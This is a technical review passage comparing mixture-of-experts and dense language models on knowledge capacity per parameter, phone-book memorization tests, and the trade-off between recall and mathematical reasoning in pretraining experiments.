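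The tests used dense models in the style of GPT-2, with between 1 million and 500 million parameters. An exposure is one appearance of a fact, usually in new wording, so a single pass through a large body of text can contain many exposures to the same fact. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3, whatever their depth or width. After 100 exposures, the best models stored at least 1 bit per parameter.

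Allen-Zhu and Li also trained the models further on questions about half of the people, then asked them about the other half. The models could retrieve most of the facts they had stored, although models at the very limit of their capacity lost some accuracy.

Other tests give different constants. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter for random sequences, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 for random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual answers to estimate the size of released models, cites 2 to 4. The constant evidently depends on the material and the training, so the fairest way to judge experts is to compare MoE and dense models on the same test.

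### How much capacity 32 experts provide

Allen-Zhu and Li compared dense and mixture-of-experts models by replacing each feed-forward block with 32 experts. In a layer of width $d$, attention has $4d^2$ weights and each expert has $2d^2$, for a total of $68d^2$. With one expert active, a token uses $6d^2$, or 8.8% of the total. If capacity depended on active parameters, the bits stored per total parameter would have fallen by a factor of about 11. They fell by a factor of only 1.3 after 1,000 exposures and 1.5 after 100.

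This leaves about 1.5 bits per total parameter after 1,000 exposures, or roughly $105d^2$ bits per layer. The original dense layer has $12d^2$ weights and holds about $24d^2$ bits. By this estimate, the layer with experts can hold more than four times as many facts while using half as many weights per token, which strongly supports the capacity claim. It also holds about 17 bits per active weight, more than a 16-bit number can hold, so different facts must depend on different weights.

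The routing settings made little difference. For the main result, the router sent each token to one expert. No expert could take more than one-sixteenth of the tokens during training, which is twice an even share, or more than a quarter during testing. At 100 exposures, the researchers also tried two active experts, with the training limit at either an even share or twice that, and got similar results. Deep models did slightly better with two experts and the looser limit.

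Allen-Zhu and Li don't explain the lost capacity, noting only that MoE models often need higher learning rates, which they used. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) attributes the problem to slower learning and reports a much larger loss: after 100 exposures, a model with 32 experts may acquire ten times less knowledge than a dense one. Allen-Zhu doesn't reconcile this with the earlier factor of 1.5. Adding "Canon layers", which mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it, recovered at least half of the lost capacity. These layers add very few parameters, so the model probably had room for more facts but had not learned them in time.

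Routing could slow learning if different wordings of a fact go to different experts. If a hundred exposures were split evenly among four experts, each would get only 25. This mechanism is a guess, but if it is right, the addressing claim also matters for capacity, because a router that sent every wording to the same experts would let them learn the fact sooner.

### Phone books

Jelassi and colleagues tested a simpler kind of fact by training models on phone books that pair unique five-letter names with unique eight-digit numbers. They then gave the models 1,000 of the names and asked for the numbers. A model's score was the largest book for which it got at least 90% of the numbers exactly right. The books ranged from 100,000 to 3 million entries. All the models had 12 layers, and the MoE models had 8 to 64 experts per layer, with two active for each token.

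The largest book a model could recall depended on its total parameters. MoE models matched dense models of the same total size, even when they used only 2 of 64 experts at a time. Jelassi and colleagues also report that an MoE model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many parameters. The general trend doesn't depend on this comparison, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the models. Twelve layers at a width of 1,024, the largest they list for a dense model, have about 88 million parameters, not 420 million.

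Training was short, with at most 15 passes through the book. The largest book contains about 80 million bits, which would fit in 40 million parameters at 2 bits each. Differences among models with more than 40 million parameters therefore probably reflect how fast they learned rather than how much they could hold.

Given the slow learning that Allen-Zhu reports, it is surprising that the MoE models kept up. This may be because phone book entries always take the same form, so the router can send each entry to much the same experts on every pass, whereas the wording of the biographies varies. Training on phone books with varied wording would test this.

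Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026), in *MoRE*, repeated the phone-book test with up to 1,500 passes. Scoring thousands of experts for every token takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, they replaced the router's matrix with the product of two much thinner ones, and they used the saved computation for more experts. The models in the table use about the same computation per token, with four active experts in each of six layers. Every expert has a hidden size of 8.

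| Width | Experts per layer | Total weights (estimated) | Largest book recalled | Bits per weight (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 32 | 0.4 million | 10,000 | 0.58 |
| 64 | 96 | 1.0 million | 30,000 | 0.70 |
| 128 | 32 | 1.0 million | 30,000 | 0.70 |
| 128 | 192 | 4.0 million | 100,000 | 0.59 |
| 256 | 32 | 2.8 million | 100,000 | 0.84 |
| 256 | 384 | 15.8 million | 300,000 | 0.45 |
| 512 | 32 | 8.7 million | 200,000 | 0.54 |
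| 512 | 768 | 63.0 million | 1,200,000 | 0.45 |

The estimates of total weights follow from the dimensions that Wong and colleagues list, assuming standard attention. The last column counts 23.4 bits per entry, the minimum needed to get 90% of the numbers right. (This is 90% of 26.6, less about half a bit because the answers don't show which tenth is wrong.)

At every width, the model with more experts recalled a larger book. At width 512, it had about seven times as many weights as the model with fewer experts and recalled six times as many numbers. At width 256, it had 5.6 times as many weights but recalled only three times as many numbers. Across the table, total weights vary by a factor of about 155, while the estimated bits per weight stay between 0.45 and 0.84. These rates are well below what Allen-Zhu and Li measured, but they support the same conclusion about total parameters.

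The new router was probably not responsible for the gains. In a separate comparison with 192 experts and a width of 128, models with the new router and the standard one memorized equally large books. Both routers also spread tokens fairly evenly over the experts by the end of training. Wong and colleagues explain that an even spread matters for capacity because an expert that receives too many facts can't memorize them all, and one that receives too few leaves weights unused.

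### Shortest paths

Jelassi and colleagues trained models of the same design on a task they couldn't solve from memory. Each prompt lists the connections in a graph with 50 vertices and names two of the vertices, and the model has to write a shortest path between them. The researchers trained the models on a million examples and tested them on 1,000 new ones.

Here, accuracy followed active parameters rather than total parameters. Adding experts brought limited and inconsistent gains, while widening a dense model improved its accuracy steadily. These results fit the theorem that no number of experts can make up for insufficient width, and suggest that something similar happens in 12-layer models, which the theorem doesn't cover.

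The experiment can't show that width itself was the cause. Depth and the number of active experts were the same in every MoE model, so active parameters rose only when width did. Wider models had longer vectors, but they also did more computation per token. Keeping the width fixed and activating four or eight experts instead of two would help separate these explanations.

The phone-book test asks about entries from the training data, while the path test uses new examples. Part of the contrast may therefore be between remembering and generalizing, whether or not the new problems require several steps of reasoning.

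### What capacity reveals about location

Most capacity tests don't show where a model keeps its facts. Allen-Zhu and Li removed all the feed-forward blocks from GPT-2-style models, and the models still stored close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, so attention can evidently store facts without them. With only 100 exposures, removing the blocks cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5, but shrinking them to a quarter of their size made almost no difference. The blocks seem to help models learn facts faster.

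Embeddings can hold facts too. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained small dense models on random facts of the form "subject, relation, object" and looked for the narrowest model that could learn every fact. They gave each subject and object its own token, so the embedding table grew with the number of facts. For 49,920 facts, a one-layer model of width 19 was enough. The facts carried about 700,000 bits, but the model had only 4,617 weights outside the embedding table. Storing the facts in those weights would take about 150 bits per weight, far more than a weight can hold, so most of the information had to be in the embeddings. With the embeddings counted, the model stored about 2.2 bits per parameter. A model can therefore reach the familiar rate of about 2 bits per parameter even when its attention and feed-forward block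 hold almost none of the facts.

The same reasoning can support the claim that facts are stored in the experts when expert weights far outnumber the others. Wong and colleagues' most extreme model had a width of 64 and six layers, each with 992 experts of hidden size 64. It recalled a book of 1.2 million entries, which takes at least 28 million bits to store. Its attention, router and embeddings had about 205,000 weights in total, again assuming standard attention, and could hold at most 6.6 million bits at 32 bits per weight. At least three-quarters of the information must therefore have been in the experts.

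That calculation settles the location claim only for phone numbers in one model, which has a width of just 64 and far more weights in its experts than in attention. In a wider model with fewer experts, attention may have enough weights to hold a substantial share of the facts. The calculation also doesn't support the addressing claim. Each digit of a phone number passes through four experts in each of six layers, so the information could be in a few of them or spread over many. Wong and colleagues found that tokens were routed evenly among the experts, but that is compatible with both possibilities.

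Allen-Zhu and Li found that when they removed the last layer from a dense model near its capacity limit, the model could lose much more than that layer's share of the facts. They took this as a sign that layers store facts jointly, but the last layer may instead be needed to read out facts stored in earlier layers.

### Rare facts and web text

In most of these tests, every fact appears equally often, whereas web text repeats some facts millions of times and others hardly at all. A model's capacity may therefore matter less than how quickly it learns from a few mentions. Allen-Zhu treats 100 exposures as a stand-in for rare knowledge and notes that longer training hides differences between architectures. On this view, the large penalty for MoE models after 100 exposures is more relevant to obscure facts than the small penalty after 1,000.

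Basareh and colleagues also tested skewed data, in which a fact's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank. The width needed to learn all the facts grew in much the same way as with uniform data, which shows that uneven frequencies don't by themselves reduce capacity. But even the rarest fact appeared once in every training step, for up to 40,000 steps, so the experiment can't show what happens to a fact that a model sees only 20 times.

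Web text also mixes useful facts with material hardly worth learning. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this by drawing seven-eighths of the training text from junk biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn much about them. After 100 exposures to each useful fact, capacity for useful facts was 20 times lower than without the junk. Even after 1,000 exposures, it was 1.3 times lower than after 100 exposures without junk. When the junk instead repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, it did not reduce capacity for useful facts.

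Marking the start of every useful biography with a special token removed much of the damage. At 100 exposures, it reduced the loss in capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The models weren't told what the token meant, so they must have learned during training that the text after it was worth memorizing.

These junk experiments used dense models. An MoE model might do better if its router learned to send junk to separate experts, leaving the others free for useful facts. It might also do worse, since each expert trains on only a fraction of the text. Repeating the experiment with different numbers of experts would come closer to the conditions of ordinary pretraining than any phone-book test does.

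## Pretraining experiments comparing more experts with a wider model

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns facts, grammar and problem-solving from the same text, so researchers have to use benchmarks afterwards to measure each one separately. The teams that trained the first very large MoE transformers wanted better models for the same computation and were not studying memory. But their models' benchmark scores were weak evidence that extra experts help more with recall than with reasoning.

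### Early signs

In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) started from T5, a family of dense models, and replaced every other feed-forward block with 64 or 128 experts, sending each token to one of them. Each MoE model did about as much computation per token as the corresponding T5 model but had about 35 times as many parameters. The table shows scores after fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task), with the dense model's score first in each pair.

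| Test | Base (0.2 and 7 billion parameters) | Large (0.7 and 26 billion) | XXL (11 and 395 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 24.5 → 30.7 | 29.5 → 36.9 | 42.9 → 47.5 |
| Natural Questions | 25.8 → 26.8 | 27.6 → 29.5 | 32.8 → 34.4 |
| WebQuestions | 26.6 → 27.4 | 27.7 → 31.3 | 37.2 → 41.0 |
| SuperGLUE | 75.1 → 79.5 | 82.7 → 84.7 | 89.3 → 87.5 |
| WinoGrande | 66.6 → 73.3 | 79.1 → 83.0 | – |
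| ARC Challenge | 35.5 → 32.8 | 35.5 → 35.5 | – |

The top three rows are closed-book recall tests. SuperGLUE combines several language-understanding tasks, most of which supply the text a question is about. ARC Challenge consists of hard school science questions.

In the two smaller pairs, experts helped on almost every task. At the Base size, the gain on WinoGrande (6.7 points) was larger than the gain on TriviaQA (6.2). Recall and reasoning diverged only at the largest size, where the MoE model scored 4.6 points higher on TriviaQA and 1.8 points lower on SuperGLUE. Fedus and colleagues concluded that better text prediction carried over to knowledge tasks more than to reasoning tasks. The evidence for this was thin, because the largest MoE model had trained on only about half as much text as its dense counterpart. That model also set a record on ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows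 from another, with 65.7% against a previous best of 49.4%.

Fedus and colleagues also compared MoE and dense models that predicted text equally well, as measured by perplexity. The MoE models tended to score higher on TriviaQA. The dense models often scored higher on SuperGLUE, mainly at the largest sizes. The researchers noted that confirming this would take more runs. Results from two of their MoE models, with 1.6 trillion and 395 billion parameters, are consistent with this pattern. The two had similar perplexities, but the smaller model was twice as wide and did several times as much computation per token. It scored higher on SQuAD, which asks questions about a given passage (89.6 against 87.7).

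A second large study tested models without fine-tuning them or showing them examples. In *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) paired dense models with MoE models of the same width and depth. The MoE models had 512 experts in every other layer, with two active per token, and took 19% to 30% more computation to train. All the models trained on 300 billion tokens.

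| Width | Parameters (dense, MoE) | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 125 million, 15 billion | 33.7 → 53.2 | 52.1 → 53.4 |
| 1,024 | 355 million, 52 billion | 46.2 → 64.9 | 54.2 → 57.4 |
| 2,048 | 1.3 billion, 207 billion | 58.4 → 70.5 | 58.1 → 60.9 |
| 4,096 | 6.7 billion, 1.1 trillion | 70.2 → 78.6 | 64.7 → 66.4 |

Adding experts raised scores by 8 to 20 points on HellaSwag but only 1 to 3 on WinoGrande. Enlarging the dense model from 6.7 billion to 13 billion parameters, which made it both wider and deeper, had a more even effect, adding 3.5 points on HellaSwag and 2.9 on WinoGrande. The largest MoE model therefore beat the 13-billion-parameter dense model on HellaSwag and lost to it on WinoGrande.

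Researchers disagree about how to classify HellaSwag, so it is unclear whether this contrast separates memory from reasoning. Artetxe and colleagues ran no closed-book recall test that could settle the question. Their largest MoE model predicted a collection of mathematics problems barely better than the dense model, with a perplexity of 7.63 against 7.66. But they pointed out that these problems were very different from the training text, and experts generally helped most on familiar kinds of text. MoE models matched dense models that had used 8 to 16 times as much computation on held-out text from the training sources, but only 2 to 4 times as much on other text. The weak result in mathematics could therefore reflect unfamiliar material rather than difficulty with reasoning. Artetxe and colleagues said that the cause of the differences between tasks remained unclear.

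DeepSeekMoE reported a similar contrast in 2024. Its 16-billion-parameter model did well on TriviaQA and Natural Questions for the computation it used, but less well on multiple-choice tests. The paper attributes the weaker multiple-choice results to the model's small number of attention parameters. If this is right, part of a wider model's advantage comes from its larger attention matrices rather than its feed-forward blocks.

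### A suite of dense and MoE models

These early comparisons mostly held computation per token fixed, so they couldn't show whether a weight in an extra expert helps as much as a weight in a wider dense model. Jelassi and colleagues tested this by training a set of models in the third part of the study that produced the path theorem and the phone-book test.

All the models had 20 layers. The dense ones had widths of 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096, and between 16 million and 2.1 billion parameters. The MoE models had widths of 256, 512 and 1,024, with 8, 16, 32 or 64 experts per layer. Each token used two experts per layer, so the number of active parameters depended only on the width. Jelassi and colleagues list 18 million, 58 million and 200 million active parameters for the three widths. They also trained an MoE model with a width of 256 and 256 experts, which had roughly the same total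 size as the dense model of width 2,048. The dense model used all of its 569 million parameters for every token, about 30 times as many as the MoE model.

They trained one series of models on general text and another on mathematics. Each model saw about 63 billion tokens, whatever its size. The general corpus consisted of:

- 37 billion tokens of educational web pages
- 14 billion tokens of synthetic text
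- 12 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which the models went through three times
- 1 billion tokens from the training sets of the benchmarks.

The mathematics corpus was mostly Proof-Pile 2, a 55-billion-token collection of scientific papers, mathematical web pages and code. It also included 7 billion tokens of generated exercises and about 4 billion tokens of problems with worked solutions.

Jelassi and colleagues sorted the benchmarks into three groups and averaged the scores within each:

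- **World knowledge:** TriviaQA, Natural Questions, HotpotQA, WebQuestions and ComplexWebQuestions
- **Commonsense:** ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SciQ, SIQA and WinoGrande
- **Mathematics:** SVAMP, GSM8K, GSM-Hard, Hendrycks-MATH and Minerva-MATH

The commonsense group includes some factual recall, and the world-knowledge group isn't pure either. HotpotQA and ComplexWebQuestions contain questions that require combining several facts.

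### Recall followed total size, and reasoning did not

When Jelassi and colleagues plotted world-knowledge scores against total parameters, all the models fell on roughly the same curve. An MoE model recalled about as much as a dense model of the same total size, even when it used a small fraction of its weights for each token. This matches the phone-book result, but with facts from real text.

On commonsense and mathematics, the MoE models scored lower than dense models of the same total size, so increasing the width worked better than adding experts. The team also plotted the benchmarks individually but did not tabulate the scores, which makes the sizes of the gaps hard to compare. On the plots, the commonsense averages ran only from about 39% to 53%, and random guessing would score about 31% on this mix of two-, three-, four- and five-way questions. The weakest and strongest models were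 therefore about 14 points apart, and any gap between an MoE model and a dense one was a fraction of that. The mathematics averages covered a much wider range, from about 2% to 44%.

The world-knowledge result strongly supports the capacity claim. If an MoE model with 18 million active parameters recalls about as much as a dense model with 569 million, it must recall far more than a dense model with 18 million, and the added experts must account for the difference, directly or indirectly.

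The same result is hard to reconcile with the strict claim that facts are stored only in feed-forward weights. Feed-forward blocks usually have a hidden size of four times the model's width, but Jelassi and colleagues set it equal to the width. With two matrices per block and standard attention, attention then holds two-thirds of the weights in a dense layer. The dense model of width 2,048 has about 168 million feed-forward weights, while the MoE model with 256 experts has about 671 million, four times as many in a model of similar total size. If the strict claim were true and both models stored facts equally densely, the MoE model should have recalled far more. Their similar scores suggest that the dense model also stored facts in its attention weights, or that its additional computation let it use its feed-forward weights better. The first explanation would fit Allen-Zhu and Li's finding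 that models without feed-forward blocks can still store close to 2 bits per parameter.

### Models with the same perplexity

A dense model and an MoE model of equal total size may differ in how well they have learned the training text overall. Jelassi and colleagues therefore measured each model's perplexity on 5,000 held-out sequences and compared the benchmark scores of models with similar perplexity. In these comparisons, the MoE models scored higher than the dense models on world knowledge and about the same on commonsense and mathematics.

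Two models can reach the same perplexity even if one is better at predicting names and dates and the other is better at predicting the next step in an argument. Jelassi and colleagues suggest that the MoE architecture favors memorization, so training leads MoE models to solutions that rely more on stored facts, out of the many that predict text equally well. Their recall result agrees with what Fedus and colleagues saw on TriviaQA. Their tie on reasoning is more favorable to experts than the SuperGLUE results, in which large dense models often did better at the same perplexity.

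This test also suggests an explanation for the lag in reasoning. If reasoning scores depend on perplexity in the same way for both architectures, then MoE models fall behind dense models of equal total size because they predict text less well in general, not because they have a specific weakness in reasoning. On recall, the MoE models keep up despite their worse overall fit. Adding experts should also improve reasoning for as long as it keeps lowering perplexity. The paper's summary says that reasoning saturates as experts are added, which is consistent with this prediction only if perplexity also stops improving or if the relationship between perplexity and reasoning no longer holds for models with many experts.

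But perplexity averages over every token, so two models could have the same perplexity and still differ on the few tokens that matter for a benchmark.

### Training problems and test problems

Jelassi and colleagues also looked for signs that MoE models memorize mathematics problems. Their corpus included OpenMathInstruct, a set of 1.8 million problems with solutions. The problems come from the training portions of GSM8K and Hendrycks-MATH, and another language model wrote the solutions. They picked 1,319 GSM8K problems and 5,000 MATH problems from this set, to match the size of the two test sets. Then they subtracted each model's accuracy on the test problems from its accuracy on the training problems.

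Among models with more than 159 million parameters, this gap was larger for MoE models than for dense models of the same total size. Jelassi and colleagues take this as a sign that MoE models are more likely to overfit to problems they have seen. They add that memorization may be harming the models' reasoning.

The models had plenty of opportunity to memorize, even though they went through OpenMathInstruct only once. Its two training portions together contain only about 15,000 problems, so each problem appears with about 120 different solutions on average. That is close to the 100 exposures after which Allen-Zhu and Li's models had stored about 1 bit per parameter. Other parts of the corpus, such as MetaMathQA, contain reworded versions of the same problems, and the corpus includes MetaMathQA three times.

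It is harder to tell whether the MoE models memorized more, because the gap depends on both training and test accuracy. Suppose a dense model and an MoE model both solve 50% of the training problems, but the dense model solves 35% of the test problems and the MoE model 25%. The MoE model then has the larger gap (25 points against 15) without having remembered more of the training problems. MoE models did worse on the mathematics benchmarks at equal total size, so lower test accuracy may explain part of their larger gap. Comparing models with equal test accuracy would be more informative. If the MoE model still solved more of the training problems, memorization would be the natural explanation.

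A larger gap could also arise if each expert learns a skill from only a share of the examples, a possibility that Ghosh and colleagues' bound raises. This could happen even if experts aren't good at storing facts.

### What else differed between the models

The suite compares models under consistent conditions, but some of those conditions affect how far the results extend.

Jelassi and colleagues included three copies of each benchmark's training set in the general corpus so that the models would be familiar with the tasks. The models therefore saw thousands of quiz questions before the test. If a test question has the same answer as a training question, a model can get it right from the training question without having learned the fact from Wikipedia. That would still be recall from the weights, so it hardly affects the capacity claim, but it makes the suite a weaker guide to how well models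 pick up facts from text that mentions them in passing. Commonsense scores also partly reflect how much a model learned from the HellaSwag and WinoGrande training examples.

The models were also small. The largest dense one had 2.1 billion parameters, far fewer than current models such as Marin. Artetxe and colleagues found that the advantage of experts shrank as their models grew. Dense models needed about four times as much computation to match their MoE models at the smaller budgets, but only about twice as much at the largest. Experiments with models this small can't show whether recall and reasoning benefit differently at larger scales.

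All the models were trained with a learning rate of 0.001. MoE models often need higher rates than dense ones, so using one rate for both could favor one type over the other.

The most important limitation, which the shortest-path experiment shares, is that the effect of width can't be separated from the effect of computation. Doubling the width also quadrupled the number of attention weights and the size of each expert. The benefit for reasoning could therefore come from attention, as the DeepSeekMoE team's explanation implies, rather than from longer vectors.

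Designs with more and smaller experts, such as DeepSeekMoE, can set expert size independently of model width. Jelassi and colleagues left other forms of routing to future work, so it is unclear whether a model with many small active experts would fall as far behind in mathematics.

### Matching by active or by total parameters

Whether an MoE model looks better than a dense one can depend on the size of the dense model chosen for comparison. A dense model with the same number of active parameters does about the same computation per token, so this comparison suits a developer limited mainly by computation. A dense model with the same total number of parameters uses the same amount of memory. Jelassi and colleagues cite earlier work that claimed MoE models "will always look worse" at equal total size, but their own results support that claim only for reasoning.

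A very small experiment shows the effect of the choice clearly. Wael (2026), in *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, trained one MoE model and two dense ones on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The MoE model had four experts per layer, with two active. One dense model had the same number of active parameters as the MoE model, and the other had the same total. All three had four layers and trained on the same 426 million tokens, each with three random seeds. The figures without embeddings follow from the parameter counts Wael lists.

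| Model | Width | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total without embeddings | Active without embeddings | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, equal active size | 320 | 14.89 million | 14.89 million | 5.29 million | 5.29 million | 1.6545 |
| MoE | 256 | 21.06 million | 14.77 million | 13.37 million | 7.08 million | 1.5788 |
| Dense, equal total size | 384 | 21.06 million | 21.06 million | 9.54 million | 9.54 million | 1.5608 |

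A lower loss means better prediction. The MoE model's loss was 0.076 lower than that of the dense model of equal active size and 0.018 higher than that of the dense model of equal total size, so it recovered about 80% of the difference between the two. The order was the same for every seed. Whether experts appear to improve a model or make it worse in this experiment therefore depends on which dense model is used for comparison.

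The comparison also depends on whether parameter counts include the embedding table, which holds more than half of the active weights in models this small. Without it, the MoE model has 34% more active parameters than the dense model meant to match it on active parameters, and 40% more total parameters than the one meant to match it on total parameters. Matching the remaining weights instead would probably make the results less favorable to the MoE model in both comparisons. Excluding the table also has a drawback, because these models use it again to score every possible next token, which takes computation. In a large model, embeddings are a much smaller share of the weights, so the two ways of counting give similar results.

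As training went on, the MoE model's lead over the smaller dense model grew, and its deficit against the larger one shrank. Wael did not see the MoE model overtake the larger dense model and does not claim that it would.

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, found that an MoE model can win even at equal total size if both models get the same amount of training computation. They approximate that amount as

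$$C\approx 6\,N_{\text{act}}\,D$$

where $N_{\text{act}}$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. An MoE model has fewer active parameters than a dense model of the same total size, so it can train on more text for the same cost. Ludziejewski and colleagues tested this with models of 1.1 billion total parameters. MoE models with two and four experts reached a lower loss than the dense model, and they needed 36% and 61% less computation per token when in use. As a rule of thumb for up to eight experts, the team says that an MoE model outperforms a dense model of the same total size if it trains on as many times more tokens as it has experts. The dense model in this rule has trained on the number of tokens that makes the best use of its computation. With 1.1 billion parameters, that would be about 8 billion tokens, against 32 billion for a model with four experts.

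Jelassi and colleagues gave all their models the same amount of text instead. By the formula above, their dense model of width 2,048 received more than 30 times as much training computation as the MoE model with 256 experts. The MoE model still matched it on world knowledge, which makes the recall result more impressive. The lag in mathematics is harder to interpret, because the MoE model might have narrowed it by training on more text. Ludziejewski and colleagues measured only the loss, so their experiments can't show whether the extra text would improve reasoning as much as it improves prediction.

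## Adding experts at a fixed compute per token: recall, commonsense and mathematics

Jelassi and colleagues kept two experts active in every model, so computation per token rose only when the models became wider. Nakamura and colleagues also varied the number of active experts. They trained many MoE models on 125 billion tokens, with different widths (512, 1,024 or 2,048), numbers of experts per layer (8 to 256) and numbers of active experts (2, 4, 8 or 16). All the models in the main experiments had 16 layers. The team trained every combination of settings at the two smaller widths, but only some at the largest.

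Each expert's hidden size is fixed at twice the model's width, so activating twice as many experts doubles the expert computation per token.

The training text consisted of 43 billion tokens of web pages, 49 billion of scientific papers, encyclopedias and books, 32 billion of mathematics and 1 billion of code. The large share of mathematics helps explain why such small models could solve word problems at all. The team tested recall with TriviaQA, commonsense with HellaSwag, and mathematics with GSM8K and GSM-Plus, which alters GSM8K problems to detect models that depend on familiar wording. A model of width 2,048 with 2 of 16 experts active scored 27.9% on TriviaQA, 42.6% on HellaSwag, 31.8% on GSM8K and 18.8% on GSM-Plus.

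### Task loss and pretraining loss

Pretraining loss averages over every token of ordinary text, most of which has nothing to do with arithmetic or trivia. To see how well a model predicts the answers to a benchmark, Nakamura and colleagues also computed a task loss. They gave the model a question followed by its correct answer and counted only the answer's tokens:

$$L_{\text{task}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(a_t\mid q,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

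Here $q$ is the prompt with the question and $a_1,\dots,a_T$ are the tokens of the correct answer. If a model gives the one-token answer "Dublin" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At 0.8, it is 0.22. "Dublin" may be the model's top choice in both cases, so task loss can improve while accuracy stays the same.

Task loss is less reliable for mathematics because a correct solution can take many forms. A model that would have reached the right number in different words gets a high loss on the reference answer. A rise in task loss is therefore convincing evidence of worse reasoning only if accuracy also falls.

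### Recall keeps improving while mathematics turns down

With width and the number of active experts fixed, pretraining loss fell steadily as the number of experts grew. Task loss and accuracy on TriviaQA and HellaSwag also improved. GSM8K and GSM-Plus improved at first, but beyond a certain number of experts their task loss rose, even though pretraining loss was still falling. Accuracy on GSM8K also stopped improving and in some cases fell.

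Models with more active parameters reached a lower pretraining loss before their performance on mathematics got worse, and their best task loss was lower. When the number of active parameters was small, adding experts helped on all four benchmarks. At larger active sizes, the best models for mathematics were denser, meaning that they used a larger share of their experts for each token, but the sparsest models still did best on TriviaQA and HellaSwag.

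Nakamura and colleagues tested whether the decline was specific to their setup. It also appeared in models with 32 layers. When they removed about 6 billion tokens of GSM8K training problems and synthetic problems derived from them, GSM8K scores fell but the trend remained. In a separate set of models trained mostly on Python code, scores on two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, followed the same pattern as the mathematics scores.

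The recall result further supports the capacity claim, because the models compared had the same training text, width and number of active experts. The mathematics result is more negative than that of Jelassi and colleagues, who found that adding experts helped less than increasing width. Here, adding experts eventually made mathematics performance worse.

### Active computation and tokens per parameter

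Nakamura and colleagues propose two causes, one of which is active computation, the amount of computation a model does for each token. Among models with the same pretraining loss, those with more active experts did better at mathematics. But when the number of active parameters stayed the same, changing the number of active experts made almost no difference, so the amount of computation appears to matter more than the number of experts it is split across.

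Within a series, the width and the number of active experts are fixed, so every model does nearly the same computation per token. Active computation therefore can't explain why scores within a series began to fall, though it can explain why some series did better than others.

The other proposed cause is the number of training tokens per total parameter. Accuracy in mathematics peaked at about 20. With 125 billion tokens, that corresponds to

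$$\frac{125\text{ billion tokens}}{20\text{ tokens per parameter}}\approx 6\text{ billion parameters}$$

The table estimates the tokens per total parameter for some of the models, assuming standard attention and leaving out the embeddings.

| Width | 16 experts | 64 experts | 128 experts | 256 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 298 | 77 | 39 | 19 |
| 1,024 | 75 | 19 | 10 | 5 |
| 2,048 | 19 | 5 | 2 | – |

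A model with a width of 512 barely reaches the optimum with 256 experts, while one with a width of 1,024 needs about 64 and one with a width of 2,048 needs about 16. Wider models have larger experts, so they pass 6 billion parameters with fewer of them. This may explain much of why denser models did better at larger active sizes.

Recall kept improving beyond that size. At a width of 1,024, going from 64 to 256 experts raises total parameters from about 6.5 billion to 26 billion. The larger model is well past the best size for mathematics but still does better on trivia than the smaller one.

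The team's explanation is that adding experts leaves each one with less of the same text to train on. With two experts active per token, each expert processes about 31 billion tokens on average in a model with 8 experts, but only about 1 billion in a model with 256. More experts provide more room for facts, but each expert gets less training in skills. This explanation is consistent with Ghosh and colleagues' bound, in which every expert adds to the amount of data needed.

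### A limit of experts or a shortage of data

If this explanation is right, more training text would postpone the decline, so the decline doesn't reflect a fixed limit on what experts can do. Nakamura and colleagues accept that larger corpora might shift the best design toward sparser models, even for reasoning. But their main experiments can't confirm the explanation, because all the models trained on the same amount of text, so a peak at 20 tokens per parameter is also a peak at 6 billion parameters. Repeating the sweep with 250 billion tokens would show which of the two matters. If it is the ratio, the peak should move to about 12 billion parameters.

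The team did train one model for longer, the one with a width of 2,048 and 2 of 16 experts active.

| Training tokens | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | GSM8K | GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 billion | 27.9% | 42.6% | 31.8% | 18.8% |
| 1 trillion | 53.5% | 53.8% | 36.3% | 21.4% |

Training on eight times as much text nearly doubled the TriviaQA score but added only 4.5 points on GSM8K. The longer run used the full versions of the same sources, which are mostly web pages. According to the team's listing, web text grew about nineteenfold, from 43 billion to roughly 830 billion tokens, while mathematics only doubled, from 32 billion to about 67 billion. The small GSM8K gain is therefore weak evidence against a shortage of data, since the run shows little about what eight times as much mathematics would do. The run also used a single number of experts, so it can't show whether the optimum moved.

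Dense models show a related contrast between knowledge and reasoning. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained dense models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters under fixed compute budgets, so larger models trained on less text. Larger models did better on knowledge questions, while smaller models trained on more text did better on programming tasks. When the team raised the share of code in the training data from about 11% to more than 80%, the best model size for programming grew. This suggests that an MoE model trained on more mathematical text would make good use of more experts. The analogy is imperfect because the larger dense models trained on less text, whereas Nakamura's larger models trained on the same amount and still got worse.

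Overfitting could explain cases where adding experts makes a model worse. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) fixed the total amount of training and repeated smaller and smaller sets of unique text. Dense models with 80 million parameters tolerated about eight repetitions, while MoE models with the same number of active parameters began to get worse at four and had fallen behind the dense models by 32. The damage tracked total parameters. A dense model with 200 million parameters was about as sensitive to repetition as MoE models with 158 million and 244 million in total, although the MoE models used only 80 million per token. The router's choices also settled early in training, so each expert kept updating on much the same small part of the text.

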